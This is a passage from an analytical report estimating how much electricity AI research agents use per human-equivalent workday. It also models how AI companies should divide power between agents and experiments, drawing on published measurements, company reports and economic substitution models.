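One decision every 80 seconds also suggests that agents counted as "running" spend much of their time waiting for a test to finish or a person to answer. A waiting agent uses almost no electricity for inference. If agents do wait that much, the number running at any one time is a poor guide to power use, because a company could double the number of waiting agents without adding chips.

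### What an agent-workday produces

The evidence on how much human work these agent-workdays produced points in very different directions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where an engineer would normally have needed two to three days. If a single agent did this at $4 an hour, it used 4 to 10 kWh, or between 1.3 and 5 kWh for each day of human work it replaced. The 1.6 kWh from Epoch AI's median is within that range. But a company picks its best cases to write about, and the two hours don't include sessions in which an agent made no progress.

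Chen and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on the same problems and gave each up to eight hours. On average, the agents beat the best human ideas after six hours. If that means six hours of work by one agent, matching a human workday took 12 to 29 kWh for inference. If all five agents worked for those six hours, it took 60 to 144 kWh. The comparison favours the agents because they could test an idea and try again, while the people had to submit theirs without seeing a result. But the agents had to beat the best of about four human ideas for each problem, and those ideas together represent more than one day of human work.

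The 800-hour project is harder to convert to electricity per human workday. It used 9,000 kWh at the corrected rate and 21,600 kWh at the forum rate, including training. Two people spent a total of 14 days on the same problem, and counting the agents' work as equal to theirs gives 640 to 1,540 kWh per workday. But the agents' result was far better, and the two people might have needed months to match it, if they ever did. Counting it as 100 workdays gives 90 to 216 kWh each. A stricter judge could count fewer than 14 workdays, because when Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. They attributed this to how they applied the method, and had tried only one way.

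People also did some of the work that the agent-workdays seem to include. Anthropic notes that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for the 800-hour project. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. An agent-workday there is mostly coding, troubleshooting and monitoring experiments, and a person decides what the work is for.

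A rough average can also be calculated for all of Anthropic. Thirty thousand agents running day and night do 90,000 agent-workdays a day, or about 17 for each of the roughly 5,300 employees the company had at the end of September. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce around four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. If every employee had produced four times as much, the agents would have added three workdays of output per person, and each added workday would have taken nearly six agent-workdays. At $4 an hour, that is 90 to 220 kWh per human workday of output, so a million workers would need 4 to 9 GW.

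The inputs to this estimate are weak, and it could be too high or too low. The poll is five months older than the count of agents, and the models improved in between, so the August gain may have been larger and the electricity per workday lower. But the poll covered research staff, who probably gain more from agents than people in sales or finance do. The estimate also assumes that the 30,000 is an average over all hours, including nights and weekends, when it may be closer to the number for a busy hour. The result is 20 to over 100 times the figure for the crashed training jobs. We would expect a large difference, because an average day includes failures, duplicated work and waiting.

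METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff and concluded in November that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A doubling of pace is small next to 17 agent-workdays per employee. The agents' work may still have been valuable, since progress also depends on the chips available for experiments, and more workers can't speed up a training run. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic redacted details of what drives the speedup, partly because they are commercially sensitive.

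## Electricity measured per agent task, and how fast it is changing

The estimates so far infer electricity use from quantities such as a stock of chips, a number of tokens or a bill. A few groups have measured it by recording the power that chips or whole servers draw while a model answers a question or repairs a program. Their results range from a quarter of a watt-hour (Wh, a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour) to more than 800 Wh per task. Most of the gap comes from differences in how long the model works on a task and how many other tasks share the chips at the same time.

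### One prompt

Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) gives the most detailed published figure for a chat prompt. The median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory around them 0.06 Wh, idle spare machines about 0.02 Wh, and the building's cooling and power losses about 0.02 Wh. The total is 1.72 times what the chips use, below the 2.1 to 2.6 we took from Epoch AI's multipliers. A narrower count gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompt.

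Two other companies have given similar numbers. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), an open database of 134 published estimates, lists a figure of 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, which came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for a large, well-run service, and that public figures based on less realistic conditions are 4 to 20 times too high. The agreement is reassuring, but Altman gave no method. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) treats all three numbers only as rough comparisons, because outsiders don't know exactly what kind of prompts they describe.

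We can convert electricity per prompt to electricity per workday if we know how long the answer is. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, uses an Epoch AI estimate of 0.3 Wh for an answer of about 530 tokens. At that rate, the 240,000 tokens a person might think in a workday, or about 450 answers, take 0.14 kWh (our arithmetic), which matches what we calculated for thinking speed on OpenAI's fleet. But an agent doesn't work by answering separate chat messages, and its electricity use per token is quite different.

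### The 348 Wh question

The most widely reported measurement of an agent's energy use comes from KAIST, a South Korean university. In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran agents on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model, and recorded the energy the chips used. The study appeared in June 2025, and Korean newspapers covered it in July 2026, after its presentation at a computer architecture conference.

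Kim and colleagues tested two agents on 50 questions from HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Reflexion tries a question, critiques its attempt and tries again. LATS explores several next steps and continues from the most promising. For comparison, the same models answered ordinary chat messages. The 70-billion-parameter model ran on eight Nvidia A100 chips and the 8-billion-parameter model on one. Kim and colleagues ran one request at a time.

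| Model | Method | Correct answers | Time per request | Chip energy per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Chat answer | not scored | 6.4 seconds | 2.55 Wh |
| 70 billion | Reflexion | 67% | 720 seconds | 348 Wh |
| 70 billion | LATS | 82% | 306 seconds | 158 Wh |
| 8 billion | Chat answer | not scored | 4.2 seconds | 0.32 Wh |
| 8 billion | Reflexion | 38% | 649 seconds | 41.5 Wh |
| 8 billion | LATS | 80% | 381 seconds | 22.8 Wh |

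Reflexion's 348 Wh is about 137 times the energy of a chat answer from the same model, almost entirely because Reflexion ran for 113 times as long (our arithmetic). The eight chips together drew about 1,740 watts while it ran, compared with 1,430 watts during a chat answer. LATS, the other agent, answered more questions correctly on less than half the energy. The small model running LATS came within two percentage points of the large one's accuracy on a seventh of the energy.

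Kim and colleagues found that the chip sat idle for up to 54.5% of the run when they ran the 8-billion-parameter model on one chip and the agent had to wait for Wikipedia or an outside calculator. Press reports often mistakenly apply this figure to the 348 Wh run, which was a different part of the study.

Kim and colleagues also estimate how much electricity agents would use if they handled all of Google's searches, about 13.7 billion a day. At 348.41 Wh each, that is 4,773 million kWh a day, or 198.9 GW averaged over 24 hours. Their arithmetic is right, and so is their comparison with average American electricity use of 477 GW, of which this would be 42%. The weak part is the 348 Wh figure, which assumes the less efficient agent at its most energy-intensive setting, on chips Nvidia introduced in 2020, with no other users' requests running on the same hardware.

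The last assumption matters most. When Kim and colleagues let many simpler agents share one chip, it answered 25 times as many HotpotQA questions per second. Even if the busy chip drew three times the power, each question would take about an eighth of the energy, and 198.9 GW would become about 24 GW (our arithmetic). Judging by the chat baseline, the reduction could be even larger. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists a benchmark in which the same 70-billion-parameter model used 0.04 Wh per query on four H100s, compared with 2.55 Wh at KAIST. If agents gained as much from newer chips and full servers, the load would be about 3 GW. They would probably gain less, because each agent's long history takes up memory that other requests could use.

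The study acknowledges that it leaves out batching, but defends this on the grounds that it also counts only the chips' electricity and that its 70-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the largest current models. KAIST's summary, however, calls the same model comparable in scale to today's commercial services. These descriptions of the model's size can't both be right. Outside estimates put GPT-5 at 50 to 300 billion active parameters, somewhere between the two.

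### Coding agents

Repairing software is closer to research than answering trivia is. Two groups have measured how much electricity agents use to do it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the power draw of a whole server with two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chips while an agent worked through 50 of these bugs, one after another. The agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each bug took 2,989 kilojoules, which is 830 Wh, or about 35 minutes at the server's average draw of 1,406 watts (our arithmetic). The AI chips used only 56% of the energy. The server's ordinary processors used 24%, since they kept running the agent's tests and searches while the AI chips waited. Fans and conversion losses made up most of the rest.

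*AgentStop* (2026) reports a far smaller number for the same benchmark. Its agent ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on a consumer device and used about 3 Wh per failed attempt, over 50 to 60 model calls. That model has about as many parameters as the one on the server but uses only about a tenth of them for each token. The agent fixed only 18.8% of the bugs. If successful attempts used as much electricity as failed ones, each repaired bug took 16 Wh (our arithmetic), about a fiftieth of the 830 Wh. Luo and colleagues do not report how many of their agent's repairs worked.

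Bahi notes that no provider has published measurements for its own agents. But outsiders can count the tokens, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, logs every call on the user's computer. Couch, who works in software, found that his median session had 24 calls and 592,000 tokens. He estimated that it used 41 Wh and that his typical day used 1.3 kWh. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, did the same for eight weeks of his own use in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls, which used 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates 170 kWh in total, or 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh a day.

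Both token counts are exact, but the energy per token is an assumption. Hausfather tried three published sets of energy factors, including Couch's, and got totals from roughly 70 to 330 kWh. We calculate that his central estimate is 0.05 kWh per million tokens and Couch's is 0.07. Both fall between the 0.01 we got from Epoch AI's server model and the 0.7 we got from token bills. At Hausfather's and Couch's rates, the 12 million tokens of the forum model's workday would take 0.6 to 0.8 kWh.

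To compare these, we have to guess how long a person would need for each task. The table assumes five minutes for a HotpotQA question and an hour for a SWE-bench bug. Neither number comes from the studies.

| Source | Energy per task | What the figure covers | kWh per workday | Load of a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Reflexion on 70 billion parameters | 348 Wh | Chips only | 33 | 1.4 GW |
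| Kim and colleagues, LATS on 70 billion parameters | 158 Wh | Chips only | 15 | 0.6 GW |
| Luo and colleagues | 830 Wh | Whole server | 6.6 | 280 MW |
| Couch's and Hausfather's factors, 12 million tokens | not applicable | Data centre | 0.6 to 0.8 | 27 to 35 MW |
| *AgentStop*, per repaired bug | 16 Wh | Consumer device | 0.13 | 5 MW |

The rows differ by up to a factor of 250, and the top and bottom rows come from small-scale tests rather than a commercial service. An all-day research agent on a leading model probably belongs in the middle, between 0.6 and 6.6 kWh, a range that includes the 1.6 kWh from Epoch AI's median. That range is well below the 90 to 220 kWh we estimated for Anthropic as a whole, which includes failed and duplicated work.

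### What makes a task expensive

Most of the tokens an agent uses come from re-reading its history at every step. In Hausfather's logs, 96% of tokens were text the model had already processed, and only 0.4% were text it wrote.

The amount of re-reading grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, an agent has produced or collected 100,000 tokens after 50 steps but has read about 2.5 million. After 100 steps, it has collected 200,000 and read about 10 million. With Couch's factors of 490 Wh per million tokens for new text and 39 Wh for stored text, the shorter task takes about 145 Wh and the longer one 480 Wh (our arithmetic, leaving out the small amount of output), so doubling the steps more than triples the electricity. This supports the forum author's doubt that one eight-hour task uses only as many tokens as eight one-hour tasks.

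Without *prefix caching*, which stores intermediate results for reuse, the 50-step task would take about 1 kWh, because the model would process the full history again at every step. Caching therefore saves most of the energy. Kim and colleagues found that it raised the number of agent requests a server could handle by an average of 5.6 times. It did almost nothing for chat, where there is little to reprocess. An agent can also shorten its history by summarising it, much as Anthropic's later research agents did with their notes.

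Batching has an even larger effect. Measured at the server level, Luo and colleagues' coding agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same machine did when it served many chat requests at once. When the model solved maths problems one at a time, with no tools and no long history, it used 32 times as much energy per token as the busy server. Running alone therefore accounts for a factor of about 32, and the long history and the waiting for tools together account for a further factor of about two (our arithmetic). A company that runs thousands of agents can fill its servers, and it can give a chip to another agent while the first waits for a test to finish. The 830 Wh is therefore closer to what one researcher with a private server would use than to what one among a million would use.

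Longer reasoning uses more energy in proportion to the number of tokens the model writes. Luo and colleagues found that turning on the model's extended thinking changed the energy per token by no more than 1%, but the model wrote 21% more tokens on easier maths problems and 75% more on harder ones.

Retries are harder to predict. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites measurements across eight leading models in which token use varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same task, and accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of tokens. Each extra attempt also tends to help less than the one before. In Kim and colleagues' tests, an early 4% gain in accuracy took about nine extra seconds of Reflexion, and the next gain of that size took another 270 seconds.

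Using smaller models is the remaining way to save electricity. Hausfather estimates that they use 5 to 7 times less energy per token than the largest ones, and increasingly uses them for searches and routine work. Whether this helps depends on the agent method, since the small Llama model was nearly as accurate as the large one with LATS but far less accurate with Reflexion.

### How fast the electricity is falling

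Chips are becoming more efficient steadily but not especially quickly, and a whole fleet improves even more slowly. Hausfather cites an Epoch AI trend in which the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. Nvidia's B300 beats this trend on paper, with 3.8 times the efficiency of the H100 after three years, but only at the lowest numerical precision it supports. Dean's figures for all-in power fall by a factor of 1.2 a year between chips made in 2024 and those made in 2027 (our arithmetic).

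Models and the software that runs them have improved much faster than chips. According to Bahi, Google says the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. A 1.4-fold improvement in chips leaves a factor of more than 20 to be explained by better software, fuller servers and smaller models. The figure depends on how Google defines the median. As Couch explains, Google ranks its models by energy per prompt and finds the one that serves the prompt in the middle. If Google moved many users to a smaller model during the year, the median could have fallen even if no model became more efficient.

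Researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI found slower improvement. They measured the accuracy of open models on chat and reasoning questions per watt of power on local hardware. Clark reports in *Import AI 435* that this rose 5.3-fold in two years, or 2.3 times a year. Accuracy per watt ignores time, so finishing twice as fast at the same power doesn't raise a model's score. The measure also covers only single questions, and no comparable series exists for agents.

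The amount of work agents do per task has also grown. Hausfather's median session in the summer of 2026 used around ten million tokens, 17 times as many as Couch's the previous winter, and about 15 times as much electricity. Comparing two people with different jobs doesn't establish a trend, but OpenAI researchers' daily bills also jumped that summer. Hausfather notes that chips have become about 150 times as efficient since 2016, but the total electricity AI uses has not fallen.

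### Why prices are a poor guide to electricity

Token prices are public and go back years, but they are only limited evidence of electricity use where these trends have gaps. Electricity was only 12% of running costs in the forum model, so cheaper chips or a price war could halve the price of a token without saving any power.

Prices also don't track how electricity use changes with the length of a request. Couch gives Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o, which are 0.3 Wh for a short question, 2.5 Wh for one with 10,000 tokens of input and 40 Wh for one with 100,000. At OpenAI's launch prices, those requests would have cost about 0.9 cents, 6 cents and 51 cents. The longest request therefore used more than twice as much electricity per dollar as the shortest (our arithmetic).

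Price ratios may not match energy ratios either. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input, but Couch cites an analysis that puts the difference in computing at about 15 times for requests of a few thousand tokens. Stored text costs a tenth as much as fresh text, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it also takes a tenth of the energy. Because stored text makes up nearly all of what an agent reads, Hausfather's estimate for his average day ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 kWh when he varied that share between 1% and 25%.

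Couch's usage cost him $15 to $20 a day and consumed about 0.07 kWh per dollar, a seventh of the corrected rate we applied to the laboratories' bills. If he is right, the agent-workdays at Anthropic and OpenAI use much less electricity than we estimated from those bills.

### Two years ahead

Suppose a human workday of output takes 200 kWh today, near the top of our estimate for Anthropic. A million workers would then need 8.3 GW. If the electricity needed for the same work falls fivefold a year, a workday of output will take 40 kWh after one year and 8 kWh after two, when the million workers would need about 330 MW.

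A fivefold yearly improvement is faster than the 2.3 times for local models and much slower than Google's 33 times, so it is possible but not something to count on. It would add up to a 25-fold improvement over the two years, and better chips would provide a factor of two. The remaining factor of 12.5, or about 3.5 times a year (our arithmetic), would have to come from better models, better software and fuller servers.

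The same improvement per token saves no electricity if the number of tokens used per workday grows fivefold every year. That could easily happen in a company that always runs its newest model at full effort, with longer reasoning, longer histories and more attempts in parallel.

| What happens each year | kWh per workday after two years | Load of a million workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens take a fifth of the electricity, and a workday needs as many as before | 8 | 330 MW |
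| Tokens take a fifth of the electricity, and a workday needs three times as many | 72 | 3 GW |
| Only the chips improve, at 1.4 times a year | 100 | 4.2 GW |
| Tokens take a fifth of the electricity, and a workday needs five times as many | 200 | 8.3 GW |

The last row is pessimistic because a company would presumably use five times the tokens only if it got more from them. If an agent-workday still took 200 kWh but produced five times as much after a year, the electricity per *human* workday of output would have fallen to 40 kWh. The tests of Reflexion suggest that extra effort helps little on questions a model can already answer. On harder problems, extra effort may be what makes the work possible, and those problems have no earlier figure to compare with because the older model couldn't have solved them with any amount of electricity.

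## The power used by the experiments that AI researchers run

The estimates so far cover the electricity that AI researchers use to think and write code, apart from a few bills that include some model training. Experiments use additional electricity. Researchers can't tell whether an idea will improve a language model just by reading it, so they have to train or run a model with the change and compare it with one without. Adding more agents to design and analyse experiments doesn't remove the need for chips to run them.

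Experiments vary greatly in how much power they use. Testing new instructions for an agent takes only inference, while testing a change to a model's design takes a training run, often several at increasing sizes. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that before the run that produces a released model, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (text that models write to train other models) and train models that they never release.

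### How companies divide their chips

Dean forecast how the leading company in the AI 2027 scenario would split its chips each year. The table gives his percentages for four periods. We calculated the power for late 2027 from his figure of 15 million H100e, at 0.55 kW each.

| Use of the company's chips | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 | Power in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 0.5 GW |
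| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% | 2.9 GW |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% | 1.8 GW |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 1.7 GW |
| Customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% | 1.1 GW |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 0.3 GW |

In Dean's forecast, AI researchers' experiments use almost six times as much power as the researchers themselves by late 2027. He keeps the researchers at 6% because he expects research labour to be plentiful by then and chips for experiments to be scarce. He calls this part of the forecast a best guess.

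His figures imply that AI researchers would have far less computing per idea than human researchers had. He estimates that OpenAI used 10,000 H100s for experiments in 2024 and, for a rough check, assumes it had 1,000 employees. That is ten chips per employee, which use 240 kWh a day. In early 2027, the 300,000 copies share about a million H100e for experiments, or 43 kWh a day per copy. If each copy does 60 human workdays of work a day, as Dean's figure of 20 times human thinking speed implies, it has 0.7 kWh for experiments per workday, about a three-hundredth of the 2024 figure (our arithmetic). More efficient chips explain less than a factor of two of that difference. A million AI researchers with as many chips each as OpenAI's employees had in 2024 would need 10 GW for experiments alone.

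Dean's 4% for 2024 is far lower than Epoch AI's estimate, based on media reports, that most of OpenAI's chips ran experiments that year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the company's research and development computing and experiments took 90%. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how each defines an experiment. Epoch AI counts any training that did not directly shape a released model, while Dean puts attempts at the next large model under training runs. Dean's four categories for research and development (researchers, experiments, synthetic data and training runs) add up to 65% of the chips in 2024, and 90% of that is 58%, which agrees with Epoch AI's "most". On Epoch AI's broader definition, experiments would have used 3,500 kWh a day per employee in 2024,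 and would use 6.2 GW instead of 2.9 GW in late 2027 (our arithmetic).

More recent data on the split between experiments and final training runs are incomplete. Epoch AI, citing The Information, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but the training figure does not separate experiments from final runs. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of its July model, that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have been at most 1% in January, but OpenAI did not publish the current figure.

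We can estimate this share roughly from OpenAI's budget. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day. We estimate that the average researcher's agents cost $940 to $3,800 a day, so every thousand researchers would account for 0.7% to 2.8% of that spending. Dean's 4% for 2026 is therefore plausible if OpenAI has a few thousand people in its research organisation. The true share would be lower because our estimates use the prices that OpenAI charges its customers.

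### The best split of a fixed power budget

A simple model shows what should determine the split. Suppose that research output depends on the amount of research labour, L, and the amount of experiment computing, E:

**Output = L^a × E^(1−a)**

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters: 1% more labour raises output by about a%. Let the company have a power budget P and give a share s of it to researchers. L is then proportional to sP and E to (1−s)P, so output is proportional to:

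**P × s^a × (1−s)^(1−a)**

The budget only multiplies output, so it doesn't affect the best value of s. Output is highest where the gain from giving researchers slightly more power equals the loss from taking it from experiments. This happens when a/s = (1−a)/(1−s), which gives s = a. If a is 0.15, the company should spend 15% of the power on researchers, whether it has 100 MW or 10 GW.

Cunningham and colleagues prove a more general version. When a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, the share of its spending that goes to each input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. A company's spending therefore reveals what its managers believe about the value of researchers and experiments, even if those beliefs are wrong.

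If we leave out Dean's other categories, researchers get 6 of every 41 parts of power in late 2027, which implies that a is about 0.15. But a company could miss the best split by a wide margin without noticing. If a is 0.15, giving researchers 30% of the power lowers output by only 6%, and giving them 5% lowers it by 7%. Even an equal split lowers output by only about a quarter (our arithmetic).

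In this model, the electricity needed per workday has no effect on the best split either. Halving it lets the same power run twice as many researchers, but output rises slightly. If a is 0.15, a hundredfold cut in the kilowatt-hours per workday only doubles research output, so most of the disagreement between the estimates in earlier sections would have a modest effect on the pace of research.

### When researchers cannot replace experiments

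The Cobb–Douglas model assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. That may not be true, because once a company has thought carefully about every experiment it can run, a further million researchers would add little.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The elasticity is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas model. Above 1, the inputs are good substitutes, and companies move heavily towards whichever becomes cheaper. Below 1, they are poor substitutes. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis.

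Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, so Epoch AI used one from American manufacturing. Tom Davidson quotes its argument that labour and capital there have an elasticity of about 0.7 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Epoch AI thinks a similar value in AI research would stop any acceleration that came from software alone. However, factories are a weak guide to AI laboratories, and a small difference in the elasticity has large effects.

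We start with 15% of the power going to researchers and assume that the electricity used per workday falls tenfold. The table shows our calculations of the new best split and the gain in research output from the same total power.

| Elasticity of substitution | Best share for researchers | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.7% | 1.15 times as much |
| 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 8% | 1.3 times |
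| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 15% | 1.4 times |
| 2.6 (good substitutes) | 87% | 3.2 times |

When researchers and experiments are poor substitutes, researchers should get a smaller share of the power if each one needs less of it. The company needs only a limited number of researchers, so it uses the power it saves for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.7, output would rise by only 1.7 times even if researchers used no electricity. If testing an idea takes a larger model every year, experiments need more power relative to researchers, and the best share for researchers also falls.

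Dean's forecast follows this pattern. Of the compute used by researchers and experiments, the researchers' share falls from 40% in 2026 to 15% in late 2027, while they become much more capable. In the Cobb–Douglas model, their share would stay the same. By our calculation, an elasticity of 0.7 would produce that fall if the compute needed for a workday fell a hundredfold relative to the compute needed for an experiment. Dean did not use this model, but his guess amounts to assuming that researchers and experiments are poor substitutes.

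### Evidence from the companies' past choices

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of computing and the computing used for research. They then used 27 observations to measure how computing per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

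The basic version of the estimate gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies increased their computing per employee by a larger proportion than the relative price fell. If this estimate is right, labour and computing are good substitutes.

The other version accounts for the growth of models. Researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the newest model, so Whitfill and Wu measure research computing by how many tests of that size it could run. Each test became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that research uses computing and researchers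 in fixed proportions.

We put somewhat more weight on the version that allows for larger models. If the basic version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should have left the elasticity roughly unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. However, the data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

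All the data also come from a period when AI systems are assumed to have done no research. The companies never had hundreds of times more researchers than before in that period, so even a precise estimate might not hold for a company that did.

### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company gained 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much research labour. The company would have extra chips to run the copies, but its computing for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate.

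The researchers thought progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips.

We can use their answers to calculate how a company should split power between researchers and experiments. In the Cobb–Douglas model, 900 times as much labour makes research 2 times faster if a is 0.10 and 20 times faster if a is 0.44. A company that believed them should therefore give researchers between 10% and 44% of that power (our arithmetic). Dean's 15% is near the low end.

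If labour and computing are poor substitutes, labour's share would fall as labour grew. Davidson gives an example with an elasticity of about 0.83 and equal weights on labour and computing. We calculate that 900 times as much labour would make research about ten times faster, and that no amount of labour could make it more than 32 times faster. An extra 1% of labour would raise output by 0.5% at the start, but by only 0.2% after the 900-fold increase.

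The interviews are weak evidence because Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional networks, none of them had seen anything like the scenario, and they spoke before coding agents were in wide use. Their reasons are more useful than their numbers. They said that small experiments are mostly limited by the time it takes to write the code, so fast copies would allow many more small experiments. Large experiments would gain less, because researchers have usually removed the bugs at a smaller scale.

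### What has happened at OpenAI

Coding agents have since given OpenAI's researchers a milder version of that scenario, with 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since its records began in January 2025. This measure counts only the people who were running experiments, although Fortune (2026) described it as experiments per researcher.

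OpenAI notes that its available computing had also grown significantly since 2025, so each experimenter may have had more of it. The evidence therefore does not show that agents made up for a shortage of chips. Counting experiments also leaves out their size. Agents that write code quickly would produce many small tests, so the count could double while electricity use barely changed.

Better evidence comes from the same month. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased model Astra after finding signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the chips that Astra had lost. The researchers evidently had other experiments ready and had been short of chips to run them. This suggests that a company's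 experiments will use whatever power it has available. However, this was a single week at one company, and the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

### How much a better model helps

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more people or chips. They measure a model's ability by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point raised research effort by more than about 15%. The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff estimated works out to about 9% per point over a rise of 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high.

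In their model, running more copies of an AI researcher raises research effort only in proportion to the copies' share of research spending. By our arithmetic from their figures, a one-point gain on the index is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies. For each point to reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. If it spent 15% of the budget that way, as Dean's split implies, each point would add only 2% to 4% to research effort.

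The result depends on two older studies that used different tasks and models. It also fits poorly with the 9%, which would require the company to spend 29% to 58% of its research budget on AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share, but think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. Either a better model is worth more than the studies suggest, or Anthropic's staff overestimated the gain.

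### When another copy is worth running

If all of a company's experiment chips are busy, an extra copy of an AI researcher can propose an experiment, but the company must drop another to run it. The extra copy is worth its electricity only if its experiment is better than the one dropped, or if it improves an experiment the company already planned to run. By this argument, a company should stop adding copies well before it runs out of power for them.

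Choosing experiments better can save a lot of computing. Suppose that one idea in ten works and that each test uses 100 kWh. Finding an idea that works then takes ten tests on average, or 1,000 kWh. Now suppose that the researchers come up with two ideas for every test and run only the more promising one, and that when exactly one of the two would work, they pick it 80% of the time. The success rate rises from 10% to 15.4%, and finding a working idea takes about 6.5 tests, or 650 kWh (our arithmetic).

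The researchers have to write and compare 13 ideas instead of ten, but they save 350 kWh. At 1.6 kWh per workday, which we derived from Epoch AI's median, that is enough electricity for more than 200 workdays of extra thought. At 200 kWh per workday, near the top of our estimate for Anthropic, it is enough for less than two. The electricity used per workday therefore matters more here than in the Cobb–Douglas model, because it determines how much thought a company can put in before each test.

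AI systems seem to be getting better at this kind of choice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wen and others (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes better than human experts did. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Anthropic is judging its own model, but an improvement is what one would expect.

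Forethought's five researchers disagreed about how much AI researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could get. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI researchers who could find more of them would speed up progress considerably. We lean towards the second view because two regular contributors to a public research contest told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

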